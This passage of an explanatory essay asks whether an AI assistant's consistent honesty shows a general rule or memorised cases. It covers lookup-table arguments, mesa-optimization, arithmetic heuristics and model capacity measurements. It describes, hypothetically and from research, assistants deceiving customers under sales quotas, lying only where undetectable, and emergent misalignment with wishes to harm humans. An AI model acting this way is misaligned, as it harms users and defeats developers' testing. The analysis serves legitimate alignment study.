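# Model Capacity, Compression, and Whether Consistent AI Behavior Reflects General Rules or Memorized Cases

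## What it means to memorize a behavior and what it means to follow a rule

Model capacity is the amount of information a neural network can store in its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. It comes up in AI safety because of the argument that a network cannot store a separate response for every situation it might meet, so a network that behaves the same way across a great many situations must have learned a general rule. The rule would then be a disposition, a stable tendency that would also show in situations nobody has tested. But networks have become very large, and a model with a trillion parameters may have room for the separate responses.

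### An assistant with a clean record

Suppose a developer puts an AI assistant in 10,000 situations where a lie would be easy or useful, and the assistant never deceives the user. Suppose also that the developer trained it on the same situations, or on close copies of them. This is a poor test, but it leaves every explanation of the assistant's record open. Such contamination does occur, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists it among the reasons why many tests of AI capabilities give limited insight into real performance.

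The assistant could contain a table with 10,000 entries, each pairing one situation with one honest response. It could instead contain a single rule against deceiving the user, or that rule plus a few exceptions for kinds of conversation in which something else determines its response. Suppose one exception covers sales chats in which the business running the assistant has set a quota, and none of the 10,000 situations is such a chat.

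Nobody reading the test record could tell the two assistants apart until case 10,001, when a customer in a sales chat asks whether a heater has a safety fault. It does, and the assistant's instructions mention a quota. The assistant with the rule tells the customer about the fault, while the assistant with the exceptions replies that the heater is fine. The table has no entry for this case, but a network always outputs something, so the answer comes from whatever else training left in the network, perhaps the nearest stored entry or a habit of agreeable sales talk.

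A related problem appears in Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), a person who has never dealt with numbers above 57 works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A skeptic objects that by "plus" the person always meant "quaddition", which agrees with addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All the person's earlier sums fit both. Kripke's question was harder than ours, because he asked whether any fact settles what the speaker meant. The candidate explanations of the assistant's behavior predict different outputs, but nobody has tried a case that would tell them apart. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a version of this problem for AI systems that can detect signs of being tested. A finite set of tests can only narrow the possibilities to a class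 of policies that comply under those tests.

### Parameters, pretraining and post-training

Nobody writes a table or a rule into an assistant by hand, so either would have to arise in training. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and every connection between units has a strength, called a weight. The weights make up nearly all of the network's parameters. When the network makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and whatever the network retains from training is stored in them.

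In pretraining, the first stage, developers train the network to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of material, mostly text. The result is a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that continuing a worked multiplication correctly requires a grasp of how multiplication works, and that continuing a story requires some model of what the characters believe and want. Since people in stories and on web forums lie, a base model can produce deceptive text as readily as honest text, depending on the document.

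Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers give the model dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust its parameters so that the assistant's replies come closer to what they want. Much of this is fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. A developer might fine-tune on example replies, or reward good replies and penalize bad ones. Researchers can also fine-tune a finished model for other purposes, such as seeing how one narrow set of examples changes it.

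The 10,000 situations would normally be part of post-training, when the network has already learned a great deal. Marks and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, hold that post-training mainly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that the network learned to imitate in pretraining, though they are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, training on 10,000 honest replies may only need to shift the network toward a character who is already honest, rather than build honesty from nothing.

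### The basic terms

A policy is the mapping from situations to responses that a trained model carries out. The other terms build on it.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | How much information a network can store in its parameters, in bits | Whether the network has space for 10,000 entries |
| Memorized policy | A policy that the network stores case by case, and which fixes nothing outside the stored cases | The table, which has no entry for the heater |
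| General policy | A policy that comes from a rule, where the rule also fixes the response to new cases | "Do not deceive the user", which covers the heater too |
| Conditional policy | A policy that follows one rule when some cue is present and another when it is absent | Honesty, except where the instructions mention a sales quota |
| Description length | The number of bits it takes to write down a rule together with the data that the rule fails to predict | The bits in "do not deceive the user", plus those for any tested case that breaks the rule |
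| Disposition | A stable tendency to act in a certain way, which would also show in situations that nobody has tested | The assistant would disclose the fault, whether or not a customer ever asks |

*SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization in language models, says there is no clear boundary between memorization and generalization, and defines memorization only roughly, as learning that involves little generalization. A blog post, *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, proposes a structural test for a lookup table, which is whether one can point to the row for a particular input, even if the rows are compressed. Readers objected that many programs are hybrids. The post's author replied with an example, a program that finds the last digit of a whole number and then looks up that digit's square in a short table. It contains a table, yet it gives the right output for every whole number. An assistant that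 sorted each situation into one of a few hundred kinds and looked up a response for that kind would likewise have a general policy, because the sorting step handles new cases.

Suppose that it takes 100 bits to identify one situation and one more bit to record whether the response was honest. The table then takes about a million bits. The sentence "do not deceive the user" has 23 characters, which at eight bits each makes 184 bits. If the assistant had lied in 50 of the tests, the description would also need a list of those cases, which would add around 5,000 bits but still leave it far shorter than the table. The 184-bit figure is too low for a network that has no concept of deception, because the network would have to store that concept as well. A pretrained network probably has it already, so the same rule can take many bits to store early in training and few later.

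Measuring compression in bits can also separate memorization from rule learning in a real network, if the true rule is known. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) does this for models that learn an artificial grammar. A model that knew the grammar completely would compress a sequence by 14.51 bits more than a model that knew nothing. If a trained model compresses familiar sequences by more than that, the surplus must be information about which particular sequences occurred in training. Nobody can calculate the corresponding figure for honesty, because nobody has a complete formal account of what an honest assistant would say.

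Disposition is an older term, and it concerns what a thing would do under certain conditions. A glass is fragile even while it sits untouched in a cupboard, because it would break if struck. On the simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object is disposed to respond in some way to certain conditions exactly if it would respond that way were the conditions to arise. This analysis has trouble with a glass in thick packing, which would not break if struck, though many philosophers would still say that it is disposed to break. Similarly, a separate filter can catch an assistant's lies before they reach anyone, so that users see an honest system whatever the model behind the filter is like.

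On the simple analysis, even the table has 10,000 dispositions, each covering a single situation. The assistant with the exceptions has a stable disposition to deceive when there is a quota. The argument from capacity requires a broad disposition that covers untested cases as well as tested ones, and the record alone does not establish one. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), which starts from Aristotle's account of character, also concludes that outputs in a sample of conditions are not enough to identify the disposition that produced them.

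### Room for the table

A million bits is far more than 184, but it is a tiny fraction of what a large network can hold. If a model with a trillion parameters could store just one bit in each, the table would take up about a millionth of its capacity. The actual capacity per parameter has to be measured, but 10,000 entries would fit easily at any plausible value.

The argument from capacity therefore has to rest on how tables grow, not on the 10,000 alone. A table gets longer with every situation it has to cover, while a rule stays the same length, so for a model of any fixed size there is some number of situations that no table inside it could cover. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* notes that passing that point would show that the program is not a table, but not that it computes the intended function. Below that point, the model has room for a table, and whether it contains one depends on whether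 training would produce a table when a rule is available.

*LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a possibility between memorizing cases and following a general rule. In this picture, a language model is a very large collection of circuits, small parts of the network that each do one narrow task. One explanation offered there compares training with evolution. Evolution selects adaptations for their usefulness across a whole lifetime, which favors general machinery. Training adjusts each weight to do better on individual examples, which may favor narrow fixes. An assistant like that could have one circuit for honesty about medicines and another for honesty about prices. Each would handle new cases in its own area, but 10,000 good results would give little assurance about an area the tests had missed.

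### Rules and exceptions in one network

Most real networks can both memorize cases and follow rules. In the standard example of English verbs, a language model learns the pattern that turns "jump" into "jumped" and applies it to verbs it has not seen, and it also memorizes that "go" becomes "went".

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, turned this into a problem they could solve mathematically. Most examples in their artificial data get a label from a fixed rule. The rest get a random label, which a learner can only memorize, and the learner isn't told which examples are which. The researchers then test the same trained model on new inputs, to see whether it applies the rule, and on the randomly labeled examples, to see whether it recalls their labels. A model with enough spare capacity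 can do well at both. How well depends on its design and on how strongly training penalizes large weights, since a heavier penalty can help the model apply the rule but make it recall fewer of the random labels. The mathematics covers only simple kinds of model. In an image experiment, deeper networks that learned their own features reduced the trade-off considerably.

Memorizing an exception can help a network keep a general rule accurate. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* gives the example of penguins, which differ from other birds in many ways. A network that stores penguins separately doesn't have to distort its general concept of a bird to fit them.

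In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained small networks on clock arithmetic, in which one adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 113. The networks saw half of all possible sums, and in the harshest runs 80% of the answers they saw were wrong. Large enough networks memorized the wrong answers and did much worse on new sums. Liu and Lu then broke each unit's weights into waves of different frequencies and kept only the strongest wave. The resulting networks got nearly every new sum right, which showed that the original networks had learned the correct rule but the memorized errors had obscured it.

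So a network can contain a rule that its behavior does not show. Liu and Lu could find this one because mathematicians already know what a network's solution to clock arithmetic looks like. They also tried sorting whole units into rule units and memory units, a method that does not rely on this knowledge, but it recovered much less. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports a similar entanglement in language models trained on reasoning problems with some wrong answers, where the circuits for working out an answer appear to lie within the circuits for recalling the memorized ones.

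### General policies that nobody wanted

A general policy applies across many situations, and it can be good or bad. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which researchers fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model then expressed a wish to harm humans or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. If the model had only memorized its training examples, its misbehavior would have been limited to programming tasks. According to Marks and colleagues, someone who slips security holes into other people's code is more likely to be malicious, so training on such code shifts the Assistant toward a malicious character. In support of this explanation, much the same training no longer makes the model broadly misaligned when the requests in the training data openly ask for insecure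 code.

Good training examples can also lead to a bad rule. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, stress that two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers in different ways and behave differently on new inputs. They also give a theoretical account of how learning could favor a simple but misaligned solution over a more complicated one that fits the data slightly better. The theory concerns an idealized statistical learner, and it is an open question how closely ordinary training resembles it.

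Suppose that in each of the 10,000 situations in the assistant's record, the user could have found out about a lie afterwards. Then "never tell a lie that the user could discover" fits the record as well as "do not deceive the user" does, and it is also a short rule that covers new cases. If the assistant follows that rule, whether it tells the customer about the heater's fault depends on whether a customer would ever notice it.

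## The argument from limited capacity, premise by premise

The assistant in the heater example may contain a table, a rule, or a rule with exceptions, and 10,000 good test results are consistent with all three. The argument from limited capacity is meant to rule out the table without anyone having to look inside the network. It has the following steps.

1. A network has a finite amount of storage.
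2. The network handles so many situations well that a separate entry for each would need more storage than it has.
3. The network must therefore produce its responses from something shorter than a table.
4. Something shorter than a table is a general rule.
5. A general rule that governs conduct is a disposition.

If all five premises hold, a developer who sees an assistant behave honestly across enough situations can expect it to be honest in untested ones. Philosophers developed the argument against a lookup table while debating whether a machine could fake intelligence by memorizing conversations. The idea that limited capacity pushes training toward general solutions comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what their developers intend.

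### A machine that stores every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine with a stored answer to everything anyone might type to it. He wanted to refute the view that intelligence is just the ability to respond sensibly to whatever someone says. The Turing test measures that ability by having a judge exchange typed messages with a machine and with a person. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which.

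Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour. The list is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed. The programmers keep the conversations in which one party makes sense throughout. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that open with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine narrows its choice to conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on until the hour is up. A smaller version is a branching tree that stores a single reply to each thing the judge might say at each point.

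This machine would pass an hour-long test, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking before the conversation began. He concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

Block knew the machine would be absurdly large. He took an estimate that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words and supposed, arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour-long conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives 10^1,500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that a machine only has to be conceivable to refute a claim about what "intelligence" means, but this doesn't help someone who wants to know what a real network contains.

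### Shieber's calculation

In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Stuart Shieber calculated how long a conversation the table could cover within the limits of physics.

Shieber first calculates how fast the table grows. People speak about 200 words a minute. English is predictable enough that a word carries only about five bits of information, so conversation runs at about 16.7 bits per second. Since *n* bits can distinguish 2^*n* conversations, a table for *t* seconds of talk needs about 2^(16.7*t*) entries, and every extra second makes it about 100,000 times larger. Shieber allows each entry a single bit, which understates the storage the table needs, so a store of *S* bits covers at most log₂(*S*) ÷ 16.7 seconds.

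Next he estimates the largest possible *S*. He assumes that every Planck volume, a cube about 1.6 × 10^−35 meters on a side, stores one bit, an assumption he calls a gross overestimate. A sphere with a radius of 6.9 billion light-years, a figure he derives from the age of the universe, would then hold about 5 × 10^183 bits. The base-2 logarithm of this number is about 610, and 610 bits of conversation last 36.6 seconds. The exact size of the universe hardly matters, because a radius ten times larger adds only 0.6 seconds.

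Most of that storage would be useless, because no signal travels faster than light and an entry billions of light-years away could not reach the judge within half a minute. If a question must reach the farthest entry and the answer must return before the test ends, the store can have a radius of at most 13.5 light-seconds, and it covers 26.9 seconds of conversation. Shieber then considers smaller, more realistic machines.

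| Storage | Density | Longest conversation covered |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere the size of the universe, ignoring signal time | One bit per Planck volume | 36.6 seconds |
| Sphere of 13.5 light-seconds, allowing for signal time | One bit per Planck volume | 26.9 seconds |
| Sphere the size of the Earth | One bit per Planck volume | 25.2 seconds |
| Sphere with a radius of one mile | One bit per Planck volume | 23.1 seconds |
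| Sphere with a radius of one mile | A trillion bits per cubic centimeter | 5.6 seconds |

Shieber concludes that the limit is too short for a genuine Turing test, so no machine that passes one can be a memorizing machine.

By the same formula, a language model with a trillion parameters, each storing one bit, could hold a complete table of conversations about eight words long. A model a thousand times larger could hold a table of conversations two words longer. So the argument from capacity against a complete table hardly weakens as models grow.

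### A table that a rule has written

Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, agreed that the table could not fit into the known universe. Even after limiting the judge to messages of up to 500 characters, made mostly of 10,000 common words, he counted about 10^367 possible messages at each turn. But he denied that such a table, if it existed, would have to be unintelligent.

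His argument starts from an ordinary program that converses intelligently, as a person would. It reads a message, works out a reply from what it knows, updates its knowledge and waits for the next message. Suppose a compiler, a program that rewrites other programs, replaces "read the message and think" with a huge list of branches, one for each possible message. Within each branch the message is already known, so the compiler can do the thinking in advance and leave only the finished reply. It then does the same for each later message in the hour, and the result is Block's table.

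None of these rewritings changes any response. If the original program believes that its husband's name is Herb, the final table has no entry for that belief, but the reply is "Herb" in every branch where the judge asks for the name. McDermott asks at what point in the rewriting the program stopped being intelligent, and finds no plausible answer.

The reply matters for dispositions even if Block is right about intelligence. A complete table written by an honest program would answer honestly in every situation, including those nobody ever tries. On the simple analysis of dispositions, the table would be as honest as the program, so a broad disposition does not strictly require a general rule inside the machine. In a real network, though, the table would be incomplete, and the honesty of whoever wrote the entries would not determine the response in situations the table didn't cover.

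### Compression in the training of AI systems

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues brought a related argument into AI alignment in a 2019 post, *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*. They studied when training produces a "mesa-optimizer", a trained model that itself searches for actions that score well by some goal. A chess-playing model that looks ahead through possible moves would be one if it learned to search during training instead of being programmed to. A mesa-optimizer is one kind of general policy, which replaces a long list of good actions with a short procedure for finding them.

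They expect almost every training method to have a simplicity bias, which they trace to three sources. Developers may explicitly penalize large or numerous weights, or design the network so that parts of it must share weights. The architecture may favor simple functions even without a penalty. The model's size also sets a hard limit on how complicated a function it can represent, so training that selects for performance will "squeeze out" as much as it can from the available space, which favors compressed policies.

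Building a larger network necessarily loosens only the limit on size. Size can also have opposing effects. The paper the post comes from, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), adds that training can find a wider range of algorithms in a larger model, which makes mesa-optimizers easier to reach. Hubinger himself later argued that larger models can end up with simpler solutions.

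Their maze example shows how strong the pressure could be. A model has to output a path through one long, complicated maze. If the maze had 100,000 junctions with two ways on at each, storing every turn would take 100,000 bits, while a procedure for finding a path through any maze might take a few thousand. If training favors short descriptions strongly enough, it could produce the general procedure from a single maze. But a network with room for millions of bits could easily store the turns, so in a large network one of the other two sources of simplicity bias would have to favor the general procedure.

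Premise 2 is false for a tabular learner, which has room for every case, so the argument does not apply to it. A tabular learner keeps a separate slot for every possible input and learns each output independently, so a change to one slot doesn't affect the others. This works for tic-tac-toe, which has a few thousand positions. Such a learner can never be a mesa-optimizer, because it has nowhere to store a procedure that serves many inputs. A neural network, by contrast, uses the same weights for many inputs, so changing a weight to fix one response may disturb others.

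Hubinger and colleagues also give an argument in which the scarce resource is training effort instead of storage. They measure effort in bits, where one bit is enough to cut the set of candidate policies in half. Let *P* be the total effort in training and *N* the number of kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training can spend *f*(*x*) of its effort on building a search procedure that contributes *x* bits in whatever situation the model is in, and spread the rest over the *N* situations. Each situation then gets

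(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

bits in total. Suppose that *P* is a million, and that a search procedure worth 20 bits costs 200,000 to build. With 1,000 kinds of situation, tuning each one by hand gives 1,000 bits apiece and building the procedure gives only 820. With 100,000 kinds, tuning gives 10 bits apiece and the procedure gives 28. The two break even at 10,000. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, but it identifies a pressure toward general solutions that comes from the diversity of the situations and would remain if storage were free.

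### Finite storage and too many situations

Premise 1, that storage is finite, is safe. A network has a fixed number of parameters, and a computer stores each with a fixed number of bits. An assistant that can search a database has storage beyond its parameters, but Shieber's limits apply to any database that could exist. Measurements of how many bits a parameter holds in practice can make the premise precise.

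Premise 2, that the situations would not fit, depends on which situations one counts. All possible conversations would exceed the model's capacity by a huge margin, but the 10,000 situations in the assistant's test record would fit easily. The argument therefore requires some reason to think the assistant handles far more situations well than those in the record.

*Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (Shieber, 2006) treats testing as a form of statistical proof. An examiner draws test conversations at random from all possible conversations. Suppose that a machine counts as generally able if it would respond sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations, and that the examiner passes it if it does so in more than three quarters of the sample. With 1,000 random tests, the chance that a machine below the one-half mark would pass is about 1 in 10^27. A machine that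 passes can therefore almost certainly handle at least half of an astronomically large set of conversations, which is more than any table of stored responses could cover.

The proof works only if the tests are drawn at random and the machine could not have been fitted to them in advance. The 10,000 situations fail this condition because the developer also trained the assistant on them, so passing them doesn't show how the assistant handles other situations. Fresh random tests would fix this, but they would show only that the assistant would pass in a large fraction of situations. If sales chats with a quota make up one situation in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 will contain none of them about nine times out of ten.

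It is also unclear how much of an assistant's conduct the network needs to store at all, if post-training mostly selects from what the network learned in pretraining. Comparing the amount of conduct developers teach with the capacity available for it is more directly relevant to premise 2 than counting possible conversations.

### Something shorter than a table

Premise 3 follows from the first two for any network that handles the situations well. This condition is needed because some data has no short description, however limited the network's capacity. Hubinger and colleagues note that a model trained to label random noise is unlikely to benefit from compression. If the labels don't fit in the network, it will get many of them wrong, and it will not find a rule behind them.

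A network smaller than a complete table can still memorize many cases. It can store a million of them individually and handle the rest by another method, as language models do with English verbs. Experiments that vary only network size, from too small to store the training examples to far larger than necessary, show how the balance between memorization and other methods shifts.

### The patchwork objection

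The main gap in the argument lies between premises 3 and 4. A network without a complete table could be a patchwork of perhaps a million unconnected local rules, like the collection of narrow circuits in the LessWrong post. Such a patchwork is far shorter than a table, but a network built this way could be honest in customer support and dishonest in sales.

Block came close to this objection in 1981. As a way to shrink his machine, he suggested combining a small number of conversation trees with a bag of tricks from a program by Joseph Weizenbaum, which imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code. The program looked for key words and ranked them. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, it picked "father" over "everybody" and asked what else came to mind about the father. Each trick works on endlessly many sentences and requires no understanding of what a father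 is. Block thought such tricks could only postpone the explosion in the size of the table, though perhaps for long enough to match human conversation.

McDermott objected that nobody had shown how a few tricks could do this. He considered a judge who says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine to recall it. A complete tree needs a separate branch for every possible name, while a program that stores the name in a slot needs only one branch. The slot is a small trick, but it is also ordinary programming, and he thought that anyone who wrote a program with enough such tricks to converse like a person would have solved the hard problems of AI research. A large enough patchwork of tricks may therefore amount to general competence. This is a good reply about competence, since a conversation can go anywhere and a patchwork with large holes would soon fail. It is weaker for conduct, because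 an assistant can be dishonest in one kind of situation and still be fluent and useful in conversation everywhere.

The most detailed evidence that trained networks do build patchworks comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The main results are for Llama3-8B, which has about eight billion parameters. The researchers replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different prompt and measured how the answer changed. The components that mattered for the answer accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these prompts. Within those components, about 200 units per layer, roughly 1.5% of each layer's units, were enough to produce correct answers.

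Most of these units respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One becomes active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the probability of answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even or within a certain range. For 226 − 68, many of the active units together raise the probability of 158, though no unit computes the subtraction itself. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important units to such patterns. When they switched off all the units for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fit it fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. They describe the mechanism as a "bag of heuristics" that is neither a robust algorithm nor memorization.

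The patchwork shows in Llama3-8B's errors, since a correct algorithm would get every sum right. On the sums the model gets wrong, there are no fewer relevant units than on the rest, but together they push less strongly toward the right answer. The mechanism also differs between the four operations, and about 45% of the important units for each operation are unique to it.

Lack of space cannot explain this outcome. About 500,000 pairs of whole numbers add up to 1,000 or less, and a table of their sums, at ten bits each, would take about five million bits. That is tiny compared with eight billion parameters, although the network has a great deal else to store. The general method for addition that children learn would take even less space. Training produced something between a table and a general method. In another of the models, whose developers had published snapshots from throughout training,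 the same kind of heuristics already accounted for most of its arithmetic performance at the earliest stage when it did arithmetic well.

Nikankin and colleagues caution that they defined the categories of pattern themselves, and that the network may not use those categories. The models they studied also read a number such as 226 as a single symbol, which makes the schoolbook method hard to use. A model that reads digit by digit might learn something more like an algorithm.

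Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to expect patchworks more widely. A short general procedure can be slow to run, and a network has limited computation for each response. They expect pressure toward short descriptions to favor search procedures, and pressure toward fast computation to favor heuristics learned in advance during training. In 2019 they suggested that many models of the time were networks of "highly-tuned heuristics", because developers used vastly more computation to train a model than to run it. Models that now reason at length before they answer use more computation for each response, which may make general procedures more practical for them.

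### How broad the rules have to be

Capacity does put some limit on a patchwork of local rules. Suppose that a network has *C* bits available for conduct, that each rule takes *c* bits, and that there are *N* kinds of situation. The network can hold at most *C*/*c* rules, so if it handles every kind correctly, each rule must cover at least *Nc*/*C* kinds on average. With ten billion kinds of situation, 1,000 bits per rule and a billion bits available, the network has room for a million rules, which must cover at least 10,000 kinds each on average. With a hundred times the capacity, that average falls to 100.

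The argument does weaken with size in this respect. A thousandfold increase in capacity lets a complete table cover conversations only two words longer, but it lets the rules in a patchwork become a thousand times narrower. The formula gives only a minimum breadth, and training may still find much broader rules than it needs to, because some kinds of simplicity bias do not depend on size. The minimum also applies only to the average, so even a small network may combine one very broad rule with several narrow exceptions, which under some conditions take very little capacity to store.

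Premise 4 needs a weaker replacement, such as "anything shorter than a table consists of rules that cover untested cases, over regions of unknown size". Researchers can investigate the size of those regions by examining a network's internal workings, as Nikankin and colleagues did, or by looking for behavior that changes sharply between contexts.

### From a rule to a disposition

If an assistant's conduct does come from one broad rule, it has a stable tendency that would show in new cases, as premise 5 requires. But we may not be able to tell from the test record what the rule is. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model rewarded for reaching the door in mazes where every door happens to be red. "Go to the door" and "go to something red" earn exactly the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, a model with the second rule will competently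 head for a red object instead of a door.

Pressure toward short descriptions can make this worse. According to the paper version, many more goals match the intended one only in training than match it everywhere, so some of the first kind will usually be simpler than any of the second. The pressure that excludes the table may then select "never tell a lie that the user could discover" over full honesty, if the network can express the first rule in fewer bits.

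A further difficulty is that being able to do something differs from being disposed to do it. Block draws this distinction in discussing intelligence. A machine might be able to respond intelligently and yet not do so, for example because its designers programmed it to believe that acting intelligently was against its interests. Roughly, a disposition is a list of what a system would do given various inputs, whereas an ability also depends on the system's internal state.

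Most of the evidence that networks compress what they learn concerns abilities such as arithmetic and grammar, where the right answer is the same whoever asks. Honesty is different because a general grasp of deception does not determine when an assistant will deceive. A pretrained network can write both truthful and deceptive text, and it needs that grasp to do either well. Limited capacity may be a good reason to think the grasp is general, but whether the assistant deceives in a given case may depend on a much smaller piece of information, such as a link between sales quotas and agreeable answers. An assistant with such a link could know that a customer would want to hear about a heater's safety fault and still say the heater is fine.

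## How much a model can store, and how much behavior it is taught

Storing a link between sales quotas and agreeable answers might take very few bits, while storing a table of 10,000 test situations takes about a million. Whether a network has that much spare capacity depends on how many bits it can hold and how many bits of data its developers train it on. Researchers have measured capacity directly in small networks, but comparing it with the amount of training data requires arithmetic and several assumptions.

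### Measuring storage with random strings

Ordinary text makes it hard to measure how much a language model has memorized, because a model that completes a sentence correctly may have stored the sentence or may just know English. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) avoids this problem by training models on random strings, where learning one string doesn't help predict any other.

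Each string consists of 64 tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes, which in ordinary text are words or pieces of words. The researchers drew each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Picking one of 2,048 equally likely tokens takes 11 bits (2^11 = 2,048), so a string contains 704 bits and has no shorter description. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and that probability determines how many bits it takes to encode the token. A token with a probability of 1/8 takes three bits, for example. A model that has never seen a string needs at least 704 bits on average to encode it. If a trained model needs only 100, the other 604 must be stored in its parameters.

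Morris and colleagues added up these savings over all the strings, then repeated the training with larger and larger sets. A model memorizes a small set almost completely, so at first the total grows in step with the data. Then it levels off at a maximum, which is the model's capacity. Beyond that point, adding strings only reduces how much the model stores of each one. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a million parameters could store about 5,100 strings whole, but if it were trained on 100,000 strings, it would retain about 36 bits of each on average.

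The plateau rises in proportion to the number of parameters, and a line fitted to the measurements has a slope of 3.64 bits per parameter. The average was 3.51 bits with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit parameters, so doubling the precision increased capacity by only about 9%. A model's file size is therefore several times its capacity. The 2026 conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, covers hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters and still gives about 3.6 bits per parameter.

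### Memorized text and learned language

On real text, the researchers have to separate two kinds of information in a model. They call information about the particular dataset "unintended memorization" and information about the process that produced the data, meaning the language and the world it describes, "generalization".

They estimate memorization by comparing the trained model with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of the language. Suppose a paragraph takes 3,000 bits to encode with no knowledge of English, 400 with the reference model, and 330 with the trained model. The 2,600 bits that the reference model saves come from knowing the language. The trained model saves another 70, which count as memorization of that paragraph. If the reference model has a weaker grasp of English than the trained one, some general knowledge will be counted as memorization.

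Models trained on web text memorized it until their capacity was full. When the researchers added more text, the models memorized particular documents less and began to generalize. This change coincided with double descent, in which a network's errors on unseen data first rise and then fall again. For the same amount of storage, a pattern that recurs in thousands of documents saves more bits than the details of any one document, so a network with limited space does better by learning the pattern. Hubinger and colleagues had predicted this effect, and it is good evidence for the argument from limited capacity wherever the data exceed the capacity.

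### Why the estimates differ

Other researchers have estimated capacities between about half a bit and four bits per parameter. Much of the difference comes from what they required a network to do.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people, each with details such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They calculated the minimum number of bits needed to encode everything a model got right, and found about two per parameter. The models had to store the facts in a form that let them answer questions such as "What is Anya Forger's birthday?" Storing facts this way is more useful than storing a string to recite from its beginning, and may take more space.

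In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, that could recall every fact in a random set. Their main result makes capacity look very large, because the number of facts grew exponentially with the network's width. But each person or place in the data needed its own row in a table of parameters at the network's input, and in the largest test that table made up 99% of the network. When they counted every parameter, capacity leveled off at 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter.

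Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, used random strings of zeros and ones and found only 0.5 to 1 bit. They presented some strings far more often than others, as happens with facts in real text, so the network had little chance to memorize the rare ones. They counted a string as memorized once the network predicted 90% of its digits, and ignored anything it had stored about strings below that threshold. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.785 bits for small transformers in a similar measurement on random labels.

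Training time also affects how much a model stores. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-string test on a small pretrained model with 2.2 million parameters. The model stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps and 3.95 after 256,000. They also tested adapters, which are small sets of new parameters that developers train on top of a model while its own parameters stay fixed. The adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter. Those attached to the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, stored about 1.5 times as much as adapters of the same size attached to the attention layers, which carry information between positions.

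| Measurement | What the network had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues, whole model | Random strings, after pretraining | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, adapters | Random strings | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, 1,000 exposures to each fact | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | The same, 100 exposures | 1 |
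| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, all recalled without error | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random binary strings of unequal frequency | 0.5 to 1 |

Most of these estimates are best read as lower limits, since longer or better-tuned training tends to raise them. However, usable capacity may be much lower in ordinary pretraining. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful facts with seven times as much worthless text, and showed the model each useful fact 100 times, capacity for those facts fell by a factor of 20. An eightfold spread in the estimates would matter a lot if capacity and data were about equal, but in most of the comparisons below they differ by much more than that.

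### Comparing capacity with the training data

The calculation assumes a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, with every parameter available. It also assumes that no text repeats and that each token gives two bits of information to a reader who already knows the language well. The two-bit figure is only illustrative. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study of fine-tuning by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, puts it at around one bit, which would halve the amounts of data below.

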